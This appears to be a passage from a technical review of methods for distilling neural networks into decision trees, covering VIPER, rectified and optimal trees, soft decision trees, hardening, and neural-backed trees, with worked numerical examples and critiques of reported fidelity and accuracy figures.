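Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the system takes action a in state s and the network controls it afterwards. V(s) is the reward if the network chooses the first action too. The weight of state s is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions, which is the reward lost by taking the worst action instead of the network's. If the network's action and the worst action are worth 10 and 9.9 in one state and 10 and 0 in another, the weights are 0.1 and 10. The VIPER algorithm resamples the data in proportion to these weights before running CART, so a record of the second state is 100 times as likely to be drawn as a record of the first. After the last round, VIPER returns the best tree from all the rounds.

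Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama give an artificial example in which ordinary fidelity is higher for the worse of two controllers. One differs from the best controller in a single state but gets no reward, because the reward can only be reached through that state. The other differs in almost every state but gets nearly the full reward. They also prove that weighting states by how much reward a wrong action would lose gives a better performance guarantee than DAGGER's. The proof requires a convex training objective, which trees do not have, so the evidence for VIPER is experimental.

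On the video game Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle as input, VIPER found a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the network did. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes. Accepting a net score one point lower reduced the sizes to 127 and 3,459 nodes. Balancing a pole on a moving cart took a tree with 3 nodes. Controlling a simulated running robot was much harder. The tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, compared with 4,189 for the network.

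Most of these trees are too large to read, and their size was also a problem for verification, the purpose of the work. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a starting position from which it would lose. Adding one node at the top fixed the fault, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the controllers VIPER extracts perform poorly when no tree of reasonable size can match the network, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. A recent variant, described in *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), avoids refitting the whole tree in each round. Its teacher is a large language model that supervises another system, and its tree starts with short rules. When the teacher contradicts a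 rule, the algorithm splits that rule at the first feature on which the old and new cases differ. Cases without a trusted rule still go to the teacher, so the tree can stay incomplete.

### Fitting to probabilities

All of these trees learn from the network's predicted class, which discards the network's confidence. *Rectified Decision Trees* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019) changes CART so that it can learn from probabilities and still produce yes-or-no tests, which a soft tree does not. The modified CART measures a node's impurity by averaging the probabilities of the examples in the node instead of counting their classes.

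A node might hold four examples to which the teacher gives positive-class probabilities of 0.99, 0.51, 0.10 and 0.10. One test would separate the first example from the rest, and another would separate the second. If impurity is computed from the classes, both tests lower the Gini impurity from 0.50 to 0.33, since each removes one positive example. If it is computed from the probabilities, it starts at 0.49, and the first test lowers it to 0.28 while the second lowers it only to 0.48. Ties between tests are common in small nodes when classes are used, because five examples from two classes, for instance, allow only six class shares, whereas averaged probabilities can take any value.

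The method also counts a node as pure when all its examples have the same most likely class, because their probabilities are almost never identical. The tree's training labels are a weighted average of the teacher's probabilities and the true labels, in case the teacher is wrong.

*Rectified Decision Trees* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020), an expanded version of the paper, reports results for ReLU networks trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers was 98.3% accurate. The rectified tree that learned from it was 88.2% accurate with 5,361 nodes, and an ordinary tree was 87.6% accurate with 5,957. Li, Bai and colleagues did not measure fidelity, but the accuracies of the network and the rectified tree imply that it was between 86.5% and 89.9%. Learning from more accurate networks hardly helped, since two convolutional networks with accuracies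 above 99% produced trees that were 88.5% and 88.6% accurate. The labels evidently did not limit the trees' accuracy, and Li, Bai and colleagues suspect that trees cannot learn the spatial relationships between pixels.

The gains were larger on tabular data with forests as teachers. For predicting income from census records, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.2% and the number of nodes fell from 7,869 to 2,286. Part of the improvement comes from how they obtained the labels. A teacher is often overconfident about its own training examples, so they divided the data into five parts and labelled each part with a teacher trained on the other four. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution when it compresses large networks for tabular data into boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. The precaution is useful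 for building an accurate tree but less suitable for explaining a particular model, because the labels come from 25 other models instead of the one being explained.

### Searching for the whole tree at once

The methods so far improve the data or the labels but keep the greedy search. An optimal-tree solver replaces it with a search for the tree that has the fewest errors among all trees within a given size. Vidal and Ferry point out that such solvers can produce surrogates if the teacher's outputs replace the true labels.

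Greedy splitting can miss the best tree, as the two-unit network shows. With uniform inputs and three leaves, a greedy program first chooses x1 > 0.5. The best second test is then x2 > 0.75 on the left side, and the resulting tree disagrees with the network on 18.75% of inputs. The best tree with three leaves starts with x1 > 2/3, a worse test on its own, followed by x2 > 2/3, and disagrees on only 16.7%.

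One family of solvers uses dynamic programming. Let E(S, d) be the smallest number of disagreements that any tree of depth d can have on a set of examples S. Once the root test is fixed, the two sides are separate problems, so

E(S, d) = the minimum over all tests of E(S_yes, d − 1) + E(S_no, d − 1)

where S_yes and S_no are the examples that pass and fail the test. With 100 candidate tests, there are 10^14 ways to fill in the seven tests of a tree of depth 3, but this recursion compares only about four million. The solvers save further work by storing the answers for sets they have already met and by abandoning a test once a bound shows that it cannot win. Another family writes the problem as a system of equations or logical conditions and passes it to a general-purpose solver. That is usually slower but makes it easy to add requirements, for example that a higher income never lowers a credit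 score.

According to Vidal and Ferry, several studies found that optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on new data. Those trees learned from true labels. Vidal and Ferry say that a teacher's labels could be used instead, but they don't report measurements of fidelity. A more certain benefit is that the solver proves its tree is optimal. If the best tree of depth 3 disagrees with the network on 12% of the sample, the user knows that a better search wouldn't reduce the disagreement and that the tree needs more depth or different tests. With a greedy program, the user can't tell whether the disagreement comes from the limits on the tree or from a poor search.

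The computation needed rises steeply with the tree's depth and the number of candidate tests, and a continuous feature can supply one test for every gap between its values. The SPLIT method optimizes the upper levels of the tree and splits greedily near the leaves, which gives nearly optimal trees in much less time. *NeuroRule* (2026) evolves sets of rules over many generations and scores each set by how well it reproduces the network's predictions, but it does not prove that the result is optimal.

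### Direct comparisons

None of these studies ran TREPAN, the Gaussian-mixture method, rectified trees and an optimal solver on the same networks. Most compared a new method only with CART or with one predecessor, so the published fidelities are not enough to rank these methods.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), the most thorough recent comparison, tested four ways of copying a model through queries and plotted fidelity against the number of queries. Its own algorithm, TRA, had the highest fidelity throughout and reached 100% with far fewer queries than the others. However, the models being copied were decision trees and random forests, whose boundaries consist of axis-aligned pieces that another tree can reproduce exactly. The study also found that copying is easier when the copy is the same kind of model as the original, an advantage that a tree imitating a ReLU network lacks.

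*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) trained networks with increasing numbers of layers on five datasets and fitted simple models to their outputs near single inputs. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the networks had more than two or three layers. Linear models did worse than ordinary trees, and trees with soft splits did better. These trees only had to match a network near one input, so a single axis-aligned tree would probably find it even harder to match a deep network over the whole input space.

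For a network that classifies tabular data, the Gaussian-mixture method has the best support, because it improved on CART in every test and needs only the training inputs and the network's answers. If the tree will have only three or four levels, an optimal solver is worth trying on the same samples. VIPER is the natural choice for controllers. I-Nets are useful mainly when the training data is unavailable, and even then their trees need checking against some real inputs, if any can be obtained.

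## Do soft decision trees imitate networks better?

On MNIST, the rectified trees described above stayed near 88% accuracy even when their teachers were more than 99% accurate. A soft tree that Frosst and Hinton distilled from a network reached 96.76% on the same task. Both kinds of tree learned from a network's probabilities, so the gap can't come from the type of label used in training. A node of a rectified tree compares one pixel with a threshold, while a node of a soft tree computes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels and sends the image down both branches in some proportion.

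Soft routing also makes the tree more tolerant of mistakes. In their survey of neural trees, Li and colleagues note that a hard tree cannot recover after taking a wrong branch. A soft tree leaves some probability on the other branch. And because gradient descent adjusts all the nodes together, an early test can still change after the later ones have formed.

### One pass through a soft tree

Frosst and Hinton choose the size of the tree before training. Node i sends the input x to the right with probability σ(β(w_i·x + b_i)) and to the left otherwise. Multiplying the branch probabilities on the way to a leaf gives its path probability, and the path probabilities of all the leaves add up to 1. Each leaf holds a distribution over the classes,

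Q_k = exp(φ_k) / Σ_j exp(φ_j)

where the φ values are numbers that the leaf learns, one for each class. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots" because they ignore the input. After training, a leaf always gives the same distribution, and the input only determines how much each leaf counts.

Suppose a tree of depth 2 with β = 10 imitates the two-unit network. The tree has three nodes and four leaves. The root computes x1 + x2 − 1, its left child computes x2 − 0.2, and its right child computes x1 − 0.5. At (0.9, 0.4), the root's sum is 0.3, so the probability of going right is σ(3) = 0.9526. The right child's sum is 0.4, so the probability of going right again is σ(4) = 0.9820. The path probability of the rightmost leaf is therefore 0.9526 × 0.9820 = 0.935.

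| Leaf | Branches | Positive class at the leaf | Path probability at (0.9, 0.4) | Path probability at (0.51, 0.52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left, left | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| B | Left, right | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.409 |
| C | Right, left | 0.80 | 0.017 | 0.273 |
| D | Right, right | 0.95 | 0.935 | 0.302 |

The tree can output either the average of its leaves' predictions, weighted by path probability, or the prediction of the most probable leaf. At (0.9, 0.4), the choice hardly matters, because the average gives the positive class a probability of 0.91 and the most probable leaf, D, gives it 0.95.

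At (0.51, 0.52), just above the network's class boundary, averaging the leaves and using the most probable leaf give different classes. The average is 0.55, so the tree classifies the input as positive, as the network does. The most probable leaf is B, whose value of 0.10 gives the negative class. A hard tree with the same tests would go right twice and end at D, which gives 0.95. No leaf holds more than half of the probability here. When one does, the hard tree always ends at that leaf, because every branch on the way to it must have a probability above one half.

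Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over the leaves was marginally more accurate, but they used the most probable leaf because an average depends on every node. In a tree of depth 8, an average involves 255 filters (their word for a node's weights), while a single path involves 8. The saving is smaller when the probability is spread out, because finding the most probable leaf can mean evaluating other paths. At (0.51, 0.52), for example, showing that B is more probable than D requires computing the right-hand side of the tree too.

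### The loss and the balance penalty

During training, each input has a target distribution T over the classes. It can be the teacher's probabilities or, as in the MNIST experiment, a mixture of those and the true label. Frosst and Hinton print the loss for one input as

L(x) = −log( Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ )

where P_ℓ(x) is the path probability of leaf ℓ. This can't be right as printed. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the outer logarithm is applied to a number that is zero or negative, for which it is undefined. The accompanying text describes something simpler, the cross entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by path probability:

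L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ

Cross entropy is low when a leaf gives high probability to the classes that are likely under the target. If the target at (0.9, 0.4) gives the positive class a probability of 1, the loss in the example is 0.17. Leaf B has a path probability of only 4%, but it contributes 0.10 of this loss because it gives the positive class so little probability. Gradient descent can lower the loss by changing B's distribution or by making the root send less of this input left.

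The cross entropy of the averaged prediction would be only 0.10. Scoring the leaves separately never gives a lower loss than scoring their average, so it penalizes trees whose leaves predict well only when averaged. Scoring them separately therefore suits a tree that will use a single leaf to make each prediction.

Training also needs a penalty to keep the branches in use. Without it, some nodes sent almost everything to one side, where the sigmoid is nearly flat and gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. For each node i, Frosst and Hinton compute the share of its inputs that go right,

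α_i = Σ_x P_i(x) p_i(x) / Σ_x P_i(x)

where P_i(x) is the probability that x reaches the node and p_i(x) is the probability that it then goes right. They add to the loss

C = −Σ_i λ_i (0.5 log α_i + 0.5 log(1 − α_i))

The penalty is 0.69λ_i for an even split and 2.31λ_i for a 99-to-1 split. Its strength, λ_i, halves with each level because a node near the bottom may have to separate only two classes, one of which may be much more common than the other. Deep nodes also see few examples in each training batch, which makes α_i unreliable, so Frosst and Hinton average it over more batches at deeper nodes. Reducing the penalty and lengthening the average with depth both improved accuracy.

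### What distillation gained

Frosst and Hinton compared distilled trees with soft trees trained on the true labels. Besides MNIST, they used Connect4, where the task is to predict a board game's outcome from a position, and Letter, which describes capital letters by simple numerical attributes. The teacher for Letter was an ensemble of networks.

| Dataset | Depth | Tree from true labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
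|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation closed about half of the gap to the teacher on MNIST but only a sixth of it on Letter.

Frosst and Hinton report these accuracies but not fidelity, though the error rates of the teacher and the tree put bounds on it. On MNIST, the teacher was wrong on 0.79% of images and the distilled tree on 3.24%, so they disagreed on 2.45% to 4.03%, and fidelity was between 96.0% and 97.6%. On Letter, the same calculation gives 76.9% to 85.1%.

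For MNIST, the range of possible agreement is narrow enough to show that distillation improved the imitation. The tree trained on true labels has 94.45% accuracy, so it can agree with the network on at most 95.2% of images, which is less than the distilled tree's minimum. But the distilled tree would agree with the network on about 96.0% of images even if their errors were independent, so it may have learned little that was specific to this network. For Letter, the tree trained on true labels has a range of 73.9% to 82.1%, which overlaps with the distilled tree's range, so the accuracies don't show which tree imitated the network more closely.

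### Soft and hard students of the same network

In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) measured fidelity directly by fitting soft trees and ordinary axis-aligned trees to the same controllers. One controller was a ReLU network with hidden layers of 24 and 48 units that used an underpowered car's position and velocity to drive it out of a valley. They trained both kinds of tree on 167,085 of the network's decisions, then compared the trees' actions with the network's on a 100 by 100 grid of states.

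The soft trees' fidelity peaked at depth 5 and then fell, probably because deeper trees overfitted. The hard trees' fidelity rose steadily up to depth 9, the greatest depth tested. Hard trees of depth 7 or more also drove as well as the network or slightly better. The best soft tree, which had 190 parameters, came close to the network, while the hard tree of depth 7 had 330 parameters. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest soft tree to earn the full reward had 52 parameters, and the smallest hard tree had 6.

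No soft tree completed the task in a racing game with 96-by-96-pixel images as input. Hard trees of depth 20 matched more than 99% of the network's actions across three tracks. That figure probably overstates how well they would match the network on new laps, because Dahlin and colleagues drew the test frames at random from the same laps as the training frames, and neighbouring frames look much alike. They don't explain why the soft trees failed, but there may have been too little training data, since each filter would have needed 9,216 weights and the data came from at most 4,068 frames.

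Soft trees do not imitate networks better in general. They did much better than axis-aligned trees on handwritten digits, where a single pixel carries little information and there are 60,000 training images. On data with two or four meaningful features, hard trees did as well or better.

### Can a person read a soft tree?

Frosst and Hinton argue that a person can understand a classification by examining the filters on the path to the chosen leaf. On MNIST at depth 8, that path has 8 filters with 784 weights each, or 6,272 weights in total. Nobody would work through these by hand, so the tree is not simulatable in Lipton's sense, despite being shallow.

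The alternative is to look at the filters as pictures. In a tree of depth 4, Frosst and Hinton show a node where only the digits 3 and 8 remain likely, and its filter picks out the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect4 tree, the root separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. These readings are plausible, but Frosst and Hinton did not test whether people could use the pictures to predict the tree's answers. They also chose spatial data so that the filters could be shown as pictures, and such pictures would help less with a table of medical measurements. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) concludes that soft, oblique tests usually make a tree much less interpretable, particularly at the level of single tests.

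Other versions are even harder to interpret. *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, 2025) feeds the outputs of a node's parent and grandparent into the node, so the node's filter can no longer be interpreted on its own.

A single path also explains a prediction fairly only if most of the probability follows it. Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, using soft trees trained to recognize objects in small colour photographs. Their nodes apply small image filters, and their leaves compute linear functions instead of holding fixed distributions. In a tree with 16 leaves, the five most probable leaves together held at least half of the probability for only 10% of images. If the probability were spread evenly, five leaves would hold 31% of it, so most predictions came from a broad mixture of leaves.

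Bertsimas and colleagues then added a penalty for spreading an input over many leaves. The share of images rose from 10% to 85%, and the best tree's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6%. With 256 leaves, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 66.1%, and it could still take 50 leaves to explain half of the probability. On hospital records, a tree trained without the penalty learned similar tests at many nodes. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that such a tree may work like a vote among near-identical classifiers, which would make its branches misleading as an explanation.

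The same study weakens the case for using distillation to improve accuracy. Its depth-8 trees, which use one weighted sum of pixels at each node and were trained without a teacher, averaged 98.27% on MNIST, compared with 96.76% for Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree. However, the linear functions at the leaves add about two million weights and constants, which makes these trees even harder for a person to follow.

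### Making the tests hard

Hardening turns a soft tree into an ordinary oblique tree. It replaces each sigmoid with a yes-or-no test on the same weighted sum and each leaf's distribution with its most likely class. Inputs that the soft tree split between several leaves now reach only one, so the predicted class changes for some of them.

In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) measured the loss on 10,000 artificial points with two features and four classes, using a soft tree with 63 nodes. They write the sigmoid's input as z/T, where the temperature T is 1/β, so a low temperature gives sharp tests.

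| Temperature during training | Soft tree accuracy | Hardened tree accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Falls from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Falls from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

At a fixed temperature of 1, the hardened tree scored more than seven percentage points lower than the soft one. Training at 0.01 from the start nearly closed this gap but produced a worse tree, because sharp sigmoids have gradients near zero for most inputs. Lowering the temperature gradually from 1 to 0.01 avoided both problems, since the gradients were large enough to learn from at the start and the soft tree was almost hard by the end. The temperature fell by the same factor at each stage, so it was 0.1 halfway through.

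Moayyedi and Yang also added a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. A node with one remaining weight is an axis-aligned test, and a node with none always sends inputs the same way, so it can be removed. After hardening, they removed branches that no input can reach and merged neighbouring leaves with the same class. Stronger penalties removed more nodes, but the strongest one they tried reduced accuracy. They trained these trees on true labels, so the results show how much hardening reduces accuracy. Hardening could reduce fidelity to a teacher by a different amount.

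In *From Soft Trees to Hard Trees*, Zeng, Yao and colleagues (2021) are more doubtful about the whole procedure. They fitted trees that predict numbers instead of classes, including one of depth 2 for a staircase function with four steps. As training continued, the soft tree generally improved, but its hardened version got worse around step 20,000 and then suddenly much better around step 30,000. Raising β brought the two closer but made training more likely to get stuck. Zeng and colleagues say that hardening works well for classification, where a prediction can shift considerably without changing the class, but Moayyedi and Yang's seven-point loss at a temperature of 1 shows that it doesn't always.

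Reducing each test to a single feature can lower performance far more. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained soft trees as controllers from rewards, without a teacher, and then converted them into axis-aligned trees. On a pole-balancing task, the average reward fell from 500, a perfect score, to 128. On a pendulum swing-up task, it fell from −310 to −1,343.

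Marton and colleagues also trained neural networks on the same tasks and fitted ordinary trees of depth 5 to the networks' outputs. These trees scored higher than the converted soft trees on all five control tasks, with a score of 446 for balancing the pole. They were larger, averaging about 60 nodes compared with 17, but fitting a hard tree directly looks like the better choice for someone who needs single-feature tests.

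### Soft trees around a single input

A soft tree may also be useful for imitating a network on only a small part of the input space. The popular method LIME explains one prediction by making many slightly altered copies of the input, running the network on each, and fitting a simple model to the outputs, with the most weight on the closest copies. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* replaces the simple model with a neural decision tree, a tree written as a small network with one hidden unit for each test and one for each leaf.

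The method first fits an ordinary tree to the altered copies and turns it into a network. It then replaces each threshold with the smooth function tanh(γu), where u is the distance from the threshold and γ controls the sharpness, and retrains the network by gradient descent. The retraining is essential. In an example with two wine features, softening the thresholds alone gave badly shaped class regions, which retraining repaired.

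The networks being explained had four hidden layers with 512, 256, 128 and 64 units. The study measures fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, so its figures cannot be compared with how often a surrogate and a network predict the same class. Across eight datasets, the neural trees averaged 0.75 and the ordinary trees 0.60. The neural trees beat the ordinary trees on every dataset and linear models on all but one, a set of house prices, where the linear model scored 0.87 and the neural tree 0.71.

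The neural trees' advantage grew with network depth. Linear models often fell below an R² of 0.2 and ordinary trees also fell behind, but the neural trees kept a high R². The study attributes this to the soft tests, which can follow smooth or slanted changes in the output that an axis-aligned tree has to approximate with steps. Retraining by gradient descent may also have contributed, since the ordinary trees were built only by greedy splitting.

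The drawback is again a less definite explanation. The experiments used γ = 1, which makes the tests very soft. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, an input that is 0.5 above a threshold gets 0.46 from the smooth test, compared with 1 from a hard test. Most predictions must then draw on many leaves, so the rule along one path describes them only loosely. The explanations also varied more when the study repeated the procedure with new random copies. On images of digits, the average similarity between the lists of feature importances was 0.82 for neural trees and 0.96 for ordinary ones, where 1 means the features have the same relative importance every time.

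## What is gained by putting the tree on the network's own features?

An axis-aligned tree on the raw inputs can only approximate the two-unit network, because the network's decision boundary, x1 + x2 = 1, is slanted. A tree that can test the hidden units' outputs needs only one test. With h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the network's score is h1 − h2, which is positive exactly when h1 > 0.

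Larger networks can be divided in the same way, as N(x) = g(F(x)), where the early layers F turn an input into a list of features and the remaining layers g turn the features into a class. A tree T then replaces only g, so fidelity compares T(F(x)) with N(x). The test h1 > 0 is easy to follow, but it means little to someone who doesn't know how the network computes h1.

### Neural-backed decision trees

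*Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) describes a tree that replaces only the network's last layer. That layer holds a weight vector for each class. To score a class, it multiplies each feature by the matching entry in the class's vector and adds up the results (an inner product). It may also add a constant to each score, which the example below leaves out. A flat tree with one root and one leaf per class, which sends each input to the leaf with the highest score, is therefore equivalent to the last layer.

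To get a deeper tree, Wan and colleagues cluster the class vectors. They start with every class in its own group and repeatedly merge the two closest groups until one is left. The order of the merges gives a tree, which they call the induced hierarchy. Each inner node's vector is the average of the class vectors below it. To classify an input, the tree takes the inner product of the input's features with the vector of each child of a node and compares the two. This is the same as checking whether one weighted sum of the features is positive, so a neural-backed decision tree is an oblique tree on learned features.

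Suppose a network has two features and four classes, and an image of a cat gives the features (1, 1.5). The cat and dog vectors are the closest pair, so they merge first, followed by the car and truck vectors.

| Class | Weight vector | Score | Network's probability | Soft tree's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Dog | (4, −2) | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Car | (0, 2) | 3 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
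| Truck | (−2, 3) | 2.5 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The node above cat and dog has the vector (4, −1) and scores 2.5. The node above car and truck has the vector (−1, 2.5) and scores 2.75. Hard inference chooses the node with the higher score at each step, so it chooses the vehicle node and ends at "car", although the network's answer is "cat".

Soft inference keeps both branches. At each node, it converts the children's scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two children is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The animal branch gets 0.44 and the vehicle branch 0.56. Within the animal branch, cat gets 0.95, so its overall probability is 0.44 × 0.95 = 0.42. Car's overall probability is 0.56 × 0.62 = 0.35, so soft inference predicts "cat", as the network does.

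The hard tree fails here because an inner node's score is the average of the class scores below it. The root picks the group with the best average, which may not contain the best class. In the example, the dog's low score brings down the average of the cat's group. So a tree built from an already trained network can choose a different class than the network does, even though both use the same features and class vectors.

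### The tree supervision loss

To reduce such disagreements, Wan and colleagues train the network again with an extra term in its loss, so that the total is

β × (the network's usual cross entropy) + ω × (the tree supervision loss)

where β and ω set the balance. For an input whose true class is y, the soft version of the second term is

L_soft = −log p_tree(y)

where p_tree(y) is the probability that soft inference gives to y. The hard version computes a cross entropy at each node on the path from the root to y:

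L_hard = −Σ_i log p_i(correct child of node i)

For the cat image, the root contributes 0.826 and the animal node contributes 0.049, so the hard loss is 0.875. The soft loss is also 0.875, because p_tree(y) is the product of the branch probabilities and the log of a product is the sum of the logs. With a single correct class, the two losses differ only if the hard loss weights the nodes unequally, for example by averaging over paths of different lengths.

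Almost all of the loss in the example comes from the root. Gradient descent can reduce this loss by raising the animals' average score, and raising the dog's score helps as much as raising the cat's. A higher dog score slightly increases the loss at the next node, but in this example it reduces the loss at the root by more. Training thus pushes the features of a cat image towards those of a dog and away from those of a car. The usual cross entropy does not have this effect because it lowers the score of every wrong class.

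Retraining changes the network, so the finished tree imitates the retrained network rather than the original. The method is therefore unsuitable for auditing a network already in use, unless the user skips the retraining and accepts more disagreement between the tree and the network.

### Accuracy on image datasets

The main experiments used photographs from CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100), TinyImageNet (200) and ImageNet (1,000). On the first three, Wan and colleagues report trees within one percentage point of the original networks' accuracy. On ImageNet the difference was under two points, and the tree's accuracy of 75.30% in June 2020 was about 14 points higher than that of the best competing tree method. Ordinary decision trees can be up to 40 points less accurate than networks on such data. The extra loss did not reduce the networks' own accuracy, and in some cases raised it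 by up to 2%.

These figures are impressive for trees, but they are less surprising given that the tree replaces only the network's last layer. That layer has no ReLU units. It computes a linear function and picks the highest score, using features that have already passed through every nonlinear step in the network. A flat tree, which chooses the class in one step, would match the network perfectly. The experiments therefore measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing the class in stages, and the loss is very small.

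The structure of the hierarchy depends on the network. Wan and colleagues compared the trees from two CIFAR-10 networks, one 4% less accurate than the other. The more accurate network's tree separated animals from vehicles at the top, while the other network's tree put frog, cat and airplane in one group. They conclude that more accurate networks give more interpretable trees. Two hierarchies judged by eye are weak evidence for a general rule, though a network that confuses cats with airplanes would plausibly also have similar weight vectors for them.

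Hierarchies that people find sensible can work badly when they don't come from the model. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) used decision trees for four image datasets, drafted by a language model and refined by people. Three models that accept both images and text then answered the question at each node. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the tree was less accurate than asking for the class directly. A wrong answer near the root permanently excluded the right class, as with hard inference in the example above. In *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.90% to 76.00% when it had to use a tree.

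The comparison with neural-backed trees is rough, because GPT-4o is an old model and wasn't trained to answer the trees' questions. Still, using the trees with GPT-4o lost 12 points, while neural-backed trees lost less than one on the same dataset. This suggests that the tests have to fit what the model has learned.

### What an inner node means

A leaf's meaning is clear because the last layer is labelled with classes, but the inner nodes have no labels. A node that separates cat, dog, horse and frog from car, truck and ship seems to distinguish animals from vehicles, but the network may be responding to something else that divides the classes the same way, such as grass and metal. Wan, Ho and colleagues (2020) make this criticism of their own method in *SegNBDT*, a later paper on image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. They write that neural-backed trees "do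 not ground decision rules in the input" and yield only hypotheses about what a node tests.

The tree shows the order in which the network's features rule out classes, but it doesn't explain the ReLU layers that compute those features, where nearly all of the network's complexity lies. This is the main objection to the approach. A person still can't simulate the model in Lipton's sense, because they would first have to compute the features by hand.

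Wan and colleagues reply by testing the hypotheses. They look up the classes on each side of a node in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, and take the most specific term that covers them all. For cat and dog, it would be "mammal". Then they collect images of classes that the network never saw in training and check which branch each image takes. If a node separates animals from vehicles, elephants should go to the animal side. On CIFAR-10, most images of unseen animals and vehicles took the expected branch. A zebra, for example, went to "animal" and then to "ungulate", the group of hoofed animals.

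Passing the test rules out the possibility that the node merely memorized which of the ten classes go left. But a node could still pass by detecting something that usually appears with animals. Elephants and zebras tend to stand on grass or earth, so a node that responded to the background would send them the same way. Wan and colleagues observe that their trees' decisions depend on context, shape and colour as well as on the type of object. The method is also less useful for large problems, because on ImageNet only some of the nodes had a fitting WordNet term. A tree for 1,000 classes with two branches at each node has 999 inner nodes, so many would have no hypothesis to test.

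Backgrounds do seem to matter in at least one similar tree. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021) fitted a tree to the features of VGG16, a network that classifies photographs. One branch held fire engines, school buses, sports cars and two kinds of aircraft. Container ships and speedboats were in a different part of the tree, with killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs. Goldfish were on their own, probably because the goldfish in the training images were in bowls. Hada and colleagues warn that such a network might misclassify an eagle standing on a road. Pictures like that, where the object and the background point to different branches, would be a better test of a node's meaning than more pictures of elephants.

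Wan, Ho and colleagues removed parts of objects from street images and measured how much a node's accuracy fell. For the node that separates cars from everything else, removing the doors reduced accuracy most in total, but headlights had the largest effect relative to their size. Windows and wheels, which other vehicles also have, mattered less. These measurements are more informative than a WordNet label because they connect the node to something in the picture.

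But the removal was imperfect. They scrambled the pixels of each part instead of blacking them out, since a black shape still has a recognizable outline. Even after they scrambled every car's pixels, a network that had labelled 53.1% of car pixels correctly still got 32.4% right. Much of the evidence must therefore lie in the outline or the surroundings.

They also asked people to choose between the tree's explanation of a prediction and a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced the prediction most. In 429 comparisons, people preferred the tree's explanation 59.9% of the time and the saliency map 33.7% of the time. When the prediction was wrong, the figures were 80.0% and 12.5%, though from only 80 comparisons. Participants did not have to predict what the model would do on a new image, so the study measures preference more than understanding. The segmentation trees scored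 2 to 4 points lower than the networks they came from, a larger loss than for most of the classifiers.

Correct final answers are no substitute for such tests. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) derived rules, not trees, from the features of 12 vision networks by training detectors for human-named concepts. Two versions of the same network classified more than 94% of the synthetic test images correctly. The rules recovered from one version were right for 93.7% of the images, and those from the other for 54.0%. A tree could likewise predict the class correctly almost every time and still have the wrong label on an inner node.

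### Fitting a sparse tree to hidden features

Hada and colleagues replaced more of the network. VGG16 has a stack of convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, followed by fully connected layers, in which each unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They kept the convolutional layers and fitted an oblique tree to the 8,192 features those layers produced. The tree replaces several layers, including some with ReLU units.

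An oblique test on 8,192 features would be hopeless to read, so the method also has to keep most weights at zero. Hada and colleagues used an algorithm called Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), which minimizes

(total classification loss) + λ Σ_i ‖w_i‖₁

where ‖w_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights at node i. A larger λ pushes more weights to zero. TAO starts with a complete tree whose weights are random and improves one level at a time, from the bottom up. At each inner node, it takes the training examples that currently arrive there and works out which child would classify each one better, given the rest of the tree. It then fits a linear classifier to send the examples to those children. Each leaf takes the most common class among its examples. The algorithm goes over the tree repeatedly, so unlike CART it can revise earlier tests. It also removes any node whose weights all reach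 zero.

The network distinguished 16 classes from ImageNet. Every classifier in the table works on the same features:

| Classifier | Test error | Nodes | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16's own layers | 6.79% | – | 8,192 |
| Oblique tree, λ = 1 | 7.90% | 39 | 1,366 |
| Oblique tree, λ = 33 | 9.56% | 31 | 408 |
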